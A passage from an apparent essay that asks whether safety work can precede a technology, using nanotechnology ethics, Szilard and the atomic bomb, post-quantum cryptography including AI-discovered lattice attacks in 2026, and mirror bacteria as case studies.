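In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer (not the Australian philosopher), complained in an article called "Mind the gap" that "as the science leaps ahead, the ethics lags behind". They had found few serious publications on the ethical, legal and social side of nanotechnology, although there was plenty of money for such work. They argued that the public might demand a moratorium on nanomaterials unless scholars closed the gap immediately. Campaigners had begun to ask whether nanotechnology would be the next asbestos.

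Scholars responded with the journal *NanoEthics*, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, according to *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009). But Nordmann and Rip thought a new gap had opened. Most of this work was what they called speculative ethics, which dealt with distant and doubtful inventions, while technologies already on their way got little attention.

In their account, the mistake is usually to start with a supposition and end up treating it as a prediction. For example, an ethicist supposes that a device might one day read people's thoughts and asks how we should protect mental privacy. By the end of the argument, the ethicist is treating the device as something that is coming and needs a response now. But nobody knew enough about how a brain adapts to an implant to predict what such a device could do, and reading thoughts would need advances in linguistics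 and psychology as well as better sensors. Meanwhile, doctors were already treating Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain with electrodes, a method that nanotechnology was improving. Ethicists mostly overlooked it, although it can also change a patient's mood and even personality.

Nordmann and Rip blamed incentives as well as taste. An ethicist who worries in print about a miraculous device makes it sound more likely, so the boldest promoters of nanotechnology were often the first to call for ethical debate. Funders had created demand for work on ethics, and philosophers met it with thought experiments, which they were used to.

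The case for speculation is that preparing for something that never happens is a smaller loss than being caught unprepared. In the 2007 collection *Nanoethics*, the editors argued that advanced nanotechnology might be a remote possibility but would be so disruptive that it deserved thought. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores what the same people could have been doing instead. Their reply seems right if the number of ethicists is fixed, but weaker if exciting scenarios attract people or money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Nordmann and Rip did not sort the hundred-odd papers into speculative and practical ones, so their claim about "most" of them rests on their own reading of the field and a couple of well-chosen examples.

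When the Arizona centre opened, its director, the political scientist David Guston, told Physics Today that people would "soon" be able to carry the contents of the Library of Congress in a brain implant the size of a sugar cube. He also spoke of health risks and economic equity.

The ethicists whom Nordmann and Rip criticised were writing eight or nine years into a programme that cost more than a billion dollars a year and had laboratories they could visit, yet many of them still focused on technologies that nobody was building. Nordmann and Rip wanted them to test the promises first and then deal with particular techniques, such as antibacterial surfaces or smaller computer chips. The visible project made this possible but did not ensure that it happened. This matters for the view that useful safety work has to wait for a project, which usually rests on the claim that nobody can aim the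 work properly until somebody is building the technology.

### Anticipatory governance

Guston's centre answered the problem of timing with what it called anticipatory governance. In a definition published by NISE Net, a network of science museums, he described this as an ability, spread widely through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". The quoted phrase presupposes Collingridge's dilemma. On this view, people should practise noticing and responding to a technology's effects before it becomes hard to change, rather than rely on predictions of those effects.

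The Arizona centre's *Annual Report for Award #0531194* divides the work into foresight, engagement and integration. For foresight, researchers and others worked through several possible futures to see what each would require of laboratories and regulators. For engagement, the centre used organised debates and museum events to ask the public what they wanted from the technology and what worried them. For integration, social scientists worked inside laboratories, where they could raise such questions while researchers were still choosing materials and methods. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes a separate NSF project on integration alone. Its premise was that discussions between social scientists and laboratory researchers could change the content of the science, "presumably for the better".

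Evaluations have done little to remove the uncertainty behind that "presumably". Youtie and colleagues studied how far the Arizona centre had connected the people who work on nanotechnology and society. The centre's papers made up a little over 10 percent of the field's publications between 1990 and early 2013 and received 14 percent of the citations. Articles in the physical and biological sciences supplied 35 percent of the citations to the centre's work, which is unusual because physical scientists seldom cite social research. The centre's senior members were in the middle of the co-authorship network, but the network was sparse, and most authors in it did not belong to any connected group.

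The evaluation also included a survey of nearly 800 people who had attended at least one of the centre's events, about half of whom replied, and interviews with 80 of them. People said they had taken away ideas more than methods. Many European scholars thought the ideas were not especially new but were impressed to see them tried on such a scale. The nearest thing to evidence that the centre changed scientific work comes from some environmental researchers who studied where nanoparticles end up. They had decided to name particular products that children were likely to eat, so that the results would mean something to the public. One environmental scientist interviewed felt that the group now had a reason to work for society's benefit, but began by saying, "I don't know if it's CNS" (the centre).

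None of this evidence is independent of the centre. The centre's own NSF grant paid for the study, and one of its four authors, Erik Fisher, worked at Arizona State and ran the laboratory project with Guston. Guston also co-wrote a companion assessment, *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering communities*, with Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues. Youtie and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't prove the centre caused the network to form, and they suggest that its wide reach may simply reflect the size of its budget. They also did not set out to learn whether any laboratory had dropped a dangerous line of work or any agency had written a better rule.

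The 2003 act requires the National Academies to review the initiative every three years and to judge whether it has "adequately considered" societal concerns. In 2006, when the centres had barely opened, the review committee wrote in *A Matter of Size* that ethical and social issues were not central to its work and that ethical questions specific to nanotechnology had "not come into focus". By 2016 the centres had a record to examine, but the committee's instructions for that year's *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* covered only how to bring nanotechnology to market and what facilities and skilled people that would take. On the available evidence, anticipatory governance in American nanotechnology created a scholarly community and a vocabulary, but nobody has shown that it changed much in the laboratory.

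### After the grants ended

The NSF renewed both centres once and then stopped paying for them in 2016. In May of that year, 110 people attended a final conference in Arizona, and NISE Net reported that museums had built the centre's ideas into many of their educational materials. The Santa Barbara team published closing reports in July. One report, *CNS Synthesis Report on IRG 1* (McCray, Mody and colleagues, 2016), described the part of the centre it covered as a ten-year experiment in large-scale collaboration. According to UC Santa Barbara's *A Distinguished Record of Accomplishment*, the Santa Barbara historians had traced the origins of the scanning tunnelling microscope, examined plans to train a "nano-workforce" and written prize-winning books. This is respectable scholarship, though little of it is safety work in any strict sense.

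Researchers from the two centres and their foreign colleagues founded a society for the study of nanoscience and emerging technologies. They later dropped "nanoscience" from its name so that it covered new technologies in general. The community that nanotechnology funding had created continued after the funding ended, and its members could study later technologies.

The nanotechnology initiative itself continued, and President Obama asked for $1.5 billion for it in 2016, the year the centres closed. By then its accounts no longer listed spending on social research separately, because officials had redrawn the spending categories in 2014 and put that research under "Foundational Research", which received about $500 million a year. Research on toxic effects still had its own category, at roughly $100 million.

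Unlike the nanotechnology money, the genome project's ethics money outlasted the project, probably because of a difference in the law. Congress set a minimum percentage in the genome institute's statute. For nanotechnology, it asked for research, centres and public discussion without fixing an amount, so the NSF could comply with grants that ran out. At a later workshop, the National Nanotechnology Initiative looked back on the two centres and concluded that there were "opportunities" to do more work on social effects again.

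## Leo Szilard and the atomic bomb before the Manhattan Project

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, began worrying about atomic bombs in 1933. The United States started its full effort to build one, the Manhattan Project, about nine years later, in late 1942. Before then, Szilard took out a secret patent, tried to stop other physicists from publishing, and helped write a letter to President Roosevelt. Unlike the scholars who studied nanotechnology's effects, he had no grant for this work and no project to react to.

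### The secret patent

In September 1933 Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed industrial atomic power as "moonshine". This annoyed him, and soon afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons have no electric charge, so an atom's nucleus doesn't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons could double at each step, and after eighty doublings there would be as many neutrons as there are atoms in about half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war the year before, and he saw that such a reaction might power a bomb.

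Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934. The law let inventors assign weapons patents to the government, which could then keep them secret. The War Office turned him down, invited him to explain his ideas at its research department in Woolwich, and turned him down again. Coombes (1935), writing as the War Office's director of artillery, saw "no reason to keep the specification secret". In February 1936 Szilard offered the patent to the Admiralty, with help from the head of the Oxford physics laboratory where he worked. According to Grace's report, which AI Impacts quotes, Szilard wrote that the process could contribute to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones and that foreign powers might use them. The Admiralty accepted the patent.

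It is not clear what Szilard hoped to achieve with his patents. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that he thought Szilard wanted to get British officials interested enough to fund the research, and never expected a patent to stop the Germans. Szilard's letters suggest further motives. In Cockcroft and Szilard (1936), an exchange with the Cambridge physicist John Cockcroft, he said that he did not consider the patents his property. He wanted disinterested scientists to control them, so that those scientists could have "some measure of influence over a socially dangerous development". He had also kept the most speculative claims unpublished because he thought they were either misleading or dangerous. He admitted that he was quite likely taking "a rather exaggerated view of these things".

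The patent was unlikely to achieve any of these aims. A secret British document could not bind a laboratory in Berlin, and the officials had little reason to pay for research. Wellerstein points out that Szilard had patented the consequences of a process that nobody had observed. Szilard imagined that a neutron would make an atom radioactive and that the atom would then release another neutron or two. He did not foresee that a nucleus could split, and his scheme relied partly on clusters of neutrons for which he had no good evidence. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary", and thinks there was no good reason in 1934 to believe the idea would work. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, allows that British ownership of the patent might have mattered if the technology had developed slowly; in the event, the world was at war and patent law was irrelevant.

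Szilard eventually lost faith in it too. On 21 December 1938, after experiments with the metal indium failed, he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month in Berlin, the chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled London to reinstate the patent.

Five years of thinking had prepared Szilard to see what fission meant, but Ord reports that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week of learning about fission. Szilard was further ahead in thinking about the consequences, and he immediately began trying to keep the idea from Germany.

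The first atomic bomb exploded eleven years after Szilard applied for the patent. Grace's fifteen-year test, however, depends on when he expected the danger, which she could not establish. AI Impacts thought it quite plausible that he expected it to be fifteen or more years away, but his letters make this doubtful. In 1936 he told Cockcroft that if the neutron clusters existed, an industrial revolution was a remote possibility "in the not too distant future". He seems to have thought the danger unlikely rather than far off.

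### Keeping papers out of print

By early 1939 Szilard was in New York and sure that war was coming. He next needed to find out whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. If it did, he wanted physicists in Britain, France and the United States to keep that secret.

Szilard meant to warn Fermi at once, but he caught a cold in the rain and spent a week or more in bed. By then Fermi had discussed the possibility of a chain reaction at a private meeting in Washington. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says that Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, with a chance of about 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, but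 that Fermi took this to mean playing down a dramatic possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium for a neutron source, and saw the neutrons on 3 March. He and Fermi's group each sent a paper to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to hold it. When Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, voted against publishing, Fermi accepted the majority's decision. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris then published the same discovery on 18 March. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, Joliot-Curie apparently refused to join the agreement because an American letter had appeared in print before everyone in the United States had signed up.

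Szilard still wanted to withhold publication, reasoning that the French would agree to secrecy once they saw that others could read their results but they could not read anyone else's. He lost the argument partly because Rabi found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the Columbia results and wrongly concluded that they were no longer secret. Szilard had told the man himself and sworn him to secrecy. Columbia published its results in April. On 22 April Joliot-Curie's team published a count of the neutrons, and a week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, which led immediately to a project in their war office.

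According to MIRI's summary of Grace's report, Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. It may well have set the timing, but withholding the results would probably not have delayed them for long. On 23 March, five days after the first French paper, Cockcroft cabled Columbia that he too had measured more than one neutron released for each one absorbed. Fission was already public, so any good laboratory could do the experiment, and the result could stay secret only if every laboratory that found it agreed to withhold it.

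The secrecy campaign did better in 1940, when it was protecting technical details. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. Fermi measured how well graphite would do this and lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but the head of Fermi's department agreed with Szilard. In May, Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, asked Szilard whether to publish a paper explaining how a reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, that might also undergo fission. Turner delayed the paper at Szilard's request. That spring, American scientists also set up a committee to which journal editors sent papers they were unsure about publishing. Compliance was voluntary, and Smyth calls the arrangement very successful. According to a 2021 review in *Inference* of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, the team that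 discovered plutonium submitted its findings to the *Physical Review* but withheld the details from publication until after the war.

The graphite figure may have been the most valuable of these secrets. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Szilard's intervention probably led them to rely on heavy water. But he adds that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Delaying Turner's paper probably achieved less, because German scientists worked out the same idea by July.

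Secrecy also gave information away, because Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals. Wellerstein told Grace that the physicists' voluntary system developed in stages into the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The people who built it expected it to be temporary, but much of it became permanent.

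By his own account, Szilard feared that Germany would build the bomb and use it in the war he expected within a year. So AI Impacts can't be right that he might plausibly have been acting fifteen years ahead even in this campaign.

### The letter to Roosevelt

The letter to Roosevelt started as a plan to keep uranium away from Germany. In July 1939, Szilard's calculations made a reactor of uranium and graphite look promising. He and the physicist Eugene Wigner began to worry that Germany might get the large stocks of uranium that Belgium controlled in the Congo. Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so they drove to Long Island to ask him to write to her. He preferred to write to a Belgian minister. An acquaintance then put Szilard in touch with Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, who offered to take a letter to the president instead.

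Szilard drafted the letter to Roosevelt, and Einstein signed it on 2 August. Not Even Past quotes the letter's warning that "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" might be possible, perhaps delivered to a port by boat. Roosevelt received it in October and appointed a committee. Szilard recalled that at the committee's first meeting, an army colonel said that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner politely replied that if so, perhaps the army's budget could be cut. The colonel then agreed to pay for some graphite.

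The Library of Congress' *Einstein’s Fateful Letter* (2020) gives the usual account that Einstein's letter led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the bomb would have come much later without it. The committee's first grant was $6,000, and by November 1941 the government had approved only about $300,000 for all its uranium projects. American officials had concluded that a bomb could not practically be built in time for the war. A British committee's report was more optimistic, but the American committee's chairman filed it away. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out what had happened to the report and persuaded several senior American scientists that a bomb was feasible. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, then took control and expanded the work. Ord credits Szilard with the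 largest role in getting the government involved, but agrees that the commitment Szilard secured was small. The programme spent over a hundred times as much in its last three years as in its first three.

Szilard's efforts to get the government to act also conflicted with his campaign for secrecy. By February 1940 he had heard nothing more from Washington, so he wrote a paper describing how to build a reactor from graphite and uranium. Einstein let the White House know that the paper would be published unless somebody stopped it. Szilard had privately asked the journal to delay publication, so the threat was at least partly a bluff, but it got the committee to meet again.

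Because the Manhattan Project was secret, informed outsiders had no visible project to react to before August 1945. Even if the project began with the German war office's work in spring 1939, Szilard's patent came about five years earlier and the first appeals for secrecy about three months earlier, so the claim that no safety work precedes a project fails here too. There is much less evidence against the claim about funding and rules. The Admiralty's 1936 secrecy order covered a single document, the publication committee was voluntary and came after Roosevelt's committee, and the borrowed $2,000 paid for research into whether a chain reaction was possible.

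### Building the bomb first as a precaution

Szilard wanted the Allies to have the bomb before Germany did. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, argued for this explicitly in the 1940 memorandum that started the British programme. They wrote that no shelter could protect a city, so the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of using one in return. They wanted production to start even if nobody intended to use the bomb to attack.

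Szilard's effort counts as anticipatory safety work in intention, since it aimed to prevent a particular harm before it could occur. Ord thinks it was a reasonable response to a real danger. Germany had the industrial capacity to build a bomb, and it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But the effort also increased some risks. Signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme, and Soviet spies passed on what the Americans learned.

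The argument also depended on Germany trying to build a bomb. Germany gave up in 1942, the year the American programme became full-scale. The Allies did surprisingly little to find this out, and Ord thinks some of the scientists might have stopped if they had known. Einstein said after the war that he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail.

Building the bomb first should not count as safety work here, because the Manhattan Project would then be its own safety programme, and safety work and the project would start together by definition. Almost any weapons programme would qualify by the same reasoning. Szilard's first plan, to warn the Belgians, does count, because keeping uranium from Germany would have reduced the danger without creating a second bomb. His requests for secrecy also count, at least when he was not using the threat of publication to speed up the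 work. His most useful contribution to the bomb was probably technical. In July 1939 he worked out the most efficient layout for a reactor, with lumps of uranium spaced through the graphite, and he later helped Fermi build the first one.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists led by Oppenheimer and Teller was studying whether a fission bomb could set off a much larger explosion by fusing light atoms. Teller noticed that the bomb would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth, which might be high enough to fuse nuclei in the air or the oceans too. If that fusion released enough heat to ignite the surrounding air or water, the reaction could spread across the planet. Oppenheimer took this to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk.

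Fusion in the hot air would release energy, but the air would also lose energy as radiation, and the reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. New calculations soon convinced the physicists, including Teller, that this could not happen and that Teller's first estimate had rested on overly pessimistic assumptions. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a report in which three of the project's scientists found that the losses always exceeded the gains, whatever the temperature. But the report dates from August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded.

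Unlike any of Szilard's efforts, this was technical safety work. It addressed a specific way the device could cause a catastrophe, and it produced an answer almost three years before the first test. Nobody could have done it in 1934, when Szilard did not know what reaction his bomb would use. The question came up when the American programme brought physicists together to work on bomb designs, but answering it did not strictly require a large project. Anyone who understood the fission bomb that Frisch and Peierls described in 1940 could have asked the same question.

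Working inside the project also made the answer harder to check. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculation wanted their country to have the weapon. Ord would have liked a second team to analyse the problem independently and a third to make the best case for stopping. He thinks the chance of a serious error needed to be well below 1 percent, and he doubts it was. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. The comparison is imperfect, since the 1942 group only had to show that losses exceeded gains, not predict an exact yield. But the designers of Castle Bravo had spent much longer on their calculation and knew far more about fusion.

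## Encryption designed for quantum computers not yet built

Cryptographers have had far longer to prepare than the bomb physicists did. They have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer would break most public-key encryption, and more than thirty years later nobody has built one. Working mostly in public, they have already designed, attacked and standardised replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography.

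### Shor's algorithm

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key over an open line. Browsers use it whenever they connect to a bank. RSA, the best-known kind, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. The public key contains the product, N, and anyone who can split N into its primes can work out the private key.

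In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed how a quantum computer could factor a number N. The method starts with a number a and takes the remainders when a, a², a³ and so on are divided by N. These remainders eventually repeat. For N = 15 and a = 7, they repeat the sequence 7, 4, 13, 1, so the period is 4. Half the period is 2, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, which gives the two factors of 15. Some choices of a fail, so the method may take more than one try.

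For the 617-digit numbers in common use, an ordinary computer can't find the period in any practical amount of time. A quantum computer could find it in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of digits. A closely related method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other main kind.

In 2001 IBM ran the algorithm on seven qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, and factored 15. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that machines able to break real keys still did not exist in December 2026. But estimates of the number of qubits needed have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that breaking a 617-digit RSA key would take 20 million qubits. By 2025 Gidney had reduced the estimate to less than a million.

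### Two histories side by side

Two kinds of suitable defence already existed in 1994. Robert McEliece had published an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes in 1978, and around the same time other cryptographers had found ways to sign messages using only scrambling functions. None of them was thinking about quantum computers, so this was luck and doesn't count as safety work.

The first meeting dedicated to the problem took place in Leuven, Belgium, in 2006. In December 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that sets civilian encryption standards, invited proposals from anyone in the world. It accepted 69 for the first round, and cryptographers spent years trying to break them. In August 2024 NIST published its first three standards. The most widely used, ML-KEM, lets computers agree on keys. ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which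 prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. Both rely on the difficulty of finding the point nearest to a given spot in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

| Period | Defences | Visible efforts to build the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2001 | No dedicated meeting or programme | US defence and intelligence agencies fund experiments; the company D-Wave starts in 1999; IBM factors 15 |
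| 2006 | First dedicated meeting | Small machines in university and company laboratories |
| 2014–2016 | EU research project of about €4 million; NIST's call for proposals | Google hires a team to build its own chips; IBM puts a five-qubit machine online |
| 2018 | NIST's first round under way | The US authorises about $1.2 billion over five years; the EU starts a €1 billion programme |
| 2024 | First three NIST standards | Google announces a 105-qubit chip |
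| 2026 | US deadlines move forward to 2030 and 2031 | A presidential order calls for a large-scale quantum computer |

This case is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. If the project began with the national programmes of 2018, dedicated safety work came twelve years earlier. But D-Wave, a named company with investors and an announced aim of building a quantum computer, started seven years before the Leuven meeting. If the project is dated from D-Wave, the earliest defensible start, the case is consistent with the claim that no safety work precedes a visible project.

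Shor's paper prompted work both on building quantum computers and on defending against them, because it gave governments their best reason to pay for the machines as well as a reason to fear them. The building work therefore didn't necessarily prompt the defensive work, although the timing of the larger commitments to new encryption suggests that progress in hardware helped to drive them. NIST also had a reason that had little to do with hardware. It observed in a 2016 report that the existing public-key systems had taken almost twenty years to deploy, so it had to begin whether or not anyone could predict when a quantum computer would be built.

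The two efforts were still moving together in June 2026, when President Trump signed one order calling for the development of a large-scale quantum computer and another calling for faster replacement of the encryption it would break (Stimers, 2026, *President Trump Signs 2 Quantum Executive Orders*). IBM's chief executive attended the ceremony and applauded both orders (Defense One, 2026). The encryption order, number 14412 (Federal Register, 2026), covers the government's high-value systems. Its deadlines are the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The previous deadline was 2035 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), and Google has set itself a target of 2029. In October NIST published guidance on which systems agencies should convert first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal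 Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

So the defenders began after the builders, but they did not wait for a machine that could do any harm.

### Why they could start without the machine

Cryptographers knew more about future quantum computers than Drexler's readers knew about assemblers, whose form they had to guess. The laws of quantum mechanics determine what any quantum computer can compute, whether engineers make it from trapped atoms or superconducting wire. Shor's paper was therefore unusually precise for a warning. It identified which cryptographic systems a quantum computer would break, and anyone with the training could check the argument.

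The defences are also mathematical, so people can attack them now. Researchers can run non-quantum attacks on existing computers and analyse quantum attacks on paper. A designer may learn within months that a scheme is hopeless. On feedback, cryptography is very far from fitting Grace's checklist.

Defenders also had a reason to hurry, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) calls this practice "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA (2026), the American agency that makes and breaks codes, states that adversaries are already doing it. Because the theft happens years before the damage, part of the danger is already present, which makes post-quantum cryptography a slightly weaker example of foresight.

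The recording problem also determined which defences people installed first. An attacker can record a message now and decrypt it later, but a forged signature is useful only if the forger has a quantum computer while somebody still trusts the old signatures. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that this is why companies have deployed ML-KEM much more widely than the new signatures. Web browsers, Signal and iMessage use it. Martin reports that it protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the web.

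### Mosca's rule

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is usually credited with a rule for deciding when to start replacing encryption. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the old encryption, and z the years until a quantum computer can break it. If x + y is greater than z, it is already too late to protect everything.

At the end of 2026, an American agency that will finish replacing its key agreement at the end of 2030 has four years to go, so y = 4. According to Martin, officials worry about data that could still do damage a decade after it is stolen, so let x = 10. The sum is 14 years, so the agency is safe only if no quantum computer able to break the old key agreement arrives before the end of 2040.

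Suppose one arrives at the end of 2035, so z = 9. The agency then finishes switching five years too late, and anything it sent under the old encryption from 2026 to 2030 will become readable while it still matters. Under the previous deadline of 2035, y would have been 9 and the agency would have been ten years too late. On these assumptions, the new deadline halves the exposed period, but it doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

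The rule requires an even earlier start when y includes the time needed to invent and test the replacement. NIST's call for proposals came fourteen years before the 2030 deadline. If data must also stay secret for ten years, the work has to begin about twenty-four years before the machine is built. Extra staff could not have shortened this by much, because much of the work had to be done in sequence. People cannot deploy a standard before NIST chooses it, and NIST could not sensibly choose one before others had tried to break the candidates.

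Nobody knows z, and Gidney's estimates show that it can shrink without any change in the hardware. The rule also treats every message as equally exposed, though the owner of the first machine would probably have to choose targets carefully. A login code that expires in a minute needs little protection from a future machine.

NSA warns that the signature checks built into some hardware may be hard or impossible to update after purchase. Such checks must resist forgery for as long as the device is in use. If an agency buys one of these devices in 2028 and uses it for fifteen years, its signature checks must stay secure until 2043, even if nothing it handles is secret for more than a day.

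### How SIKE failed

SIKE, one of the candidates in NIST's competition, grew out of a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo. It was attractive because its keys were very small. The secret was a map from one elliptic curve to another. The public key gave the second curve and showed where the map sent certain known points, because the other party needed that information to compute the same shared secret.

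On 5 July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in the competition for a fourth round of study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two cryptographers in Leuven, published an attack that used the extra points and a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the secret route. SIKE was designed to resist quantum computers, but their program broke the version with the lowest security level in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

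The attack on SIKE harmed hardly anyone. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE in a browser experiment in 2019, but they had combined it with ordinary elliptic-curve encryption, so an attacker would have had to break both. NIST had other candidates, and in July it had already chosen the scheme that became ML-KEM. The main loss was some years of work by a fairly small group of specialists, though researchers have since used the mathematics of the attack to design new signature schemes.

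Because the work started early, SIKE's failure did little harm, but the flaw took a slightly alarming amount of time to find. The underlying idea had been public for eleven years, and SIKE had been in the competition for nearly five. If a quantum computer had looked imminent in 2018, governments might have rushed to choose a standard, and SIKE's small keys would have made it tempting. If they had chosen SIKE, the same attack would have exposed real traffic.

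### Attacks found with AI in 2026

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers. One describes a new quantum attack, found by an internal version of its Claude model, on module lattices, the structured kind that the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards use. According to Martin, the other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

Ryan explains that the best practical attacks had ignored this extra structure and treated these lattices as no easier to break than unstructured ones. The new attack exploits the structure, and its advantage depends on n, the size of each structured block. In the older attacks, the computation required is roughly 2 raised to a multiple of n, so doubling n from 256 to 512 doubles the exponent. In the new one, with the number of blocks fixed, the exponent grows with the square of the logarithm of n, so the same doubling increases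 it by only about a quarter, from 64 units to 81.

For large enough n, the new attack must therefore beat the older ones, but the standards keep n at 256, far below that size, and gain strength by adding blocks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that using the new attack to break even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than the older attacks need. The group, a panel of cryptographers who saw the results before publication, expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It still recommended continuing the move to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. Otto reports that Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

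Two days later, American agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them of potentially more serious discoveries, which weaken some encryption now in use. But the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish converting their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

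Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that researchers had broken P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, but he added that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do. NIST (2026) told organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, and Soghoian says the agency will soon publish a timetable for retiring the old systems sooner than planned.

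Cryptographers designed new encryption to resist quantum computers, and it is now the fix for weaknesses that AI found first. If they had waited for a working quantum computer, organisations would have no tested replacement to install in 2026. This is better evidence that useful work can begin early than anything in the history of nanotechnology or the bomb.

Some of this was luck, because the AI models might instead have found a practical attack on lattices. The review group wants NIST to standardise systems built on other kinds of mathematics, even if they are less efficient, and designers to make each scheme easy to replace. Collingridge recommended much the same for technologies in general. Soghoian warns that even with a replacement ready, a rushed conversion will cost more than a planned one and may take important systems out of service.

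## Mirror life and the call not to build it

Mirror bacteria would be cells made of molecules with the opposite handedness to those in natural life. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror bacteria, argued that nobody should make them. They wanted to stop the technology altogether, whereas the cryptographers of the 1990s had assumed that somebody would try to build a quantum computer.

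### Why immune systems might miss them

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural life mostly uses one form of each, building DNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Its molecules would still fit one another, so on its own it would function like its natural counterpart, but they would fit badly with the molecules of natural life.

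An animal's defences depend on that fit. Immune cells detect invaders with sensors that fit particular molecules, and mirror molecules may not fit them. The cells also cut an invader's proteins into pieces and display them, which helps the body start making antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria enter through small breaks in the skin and gut all the time, and the immune system clears them. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, feared that mirror bacteria might keep multiplying until they killed the host. The viruses and amoebae that keep natural bacteria in check might be unable to attack them too.

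Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was unimpressed at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. "Who cares if it's a mirror?" he thought. He changed his mind after considering the steps that come before antibodies, since a body that never detects an infection may never start making them.

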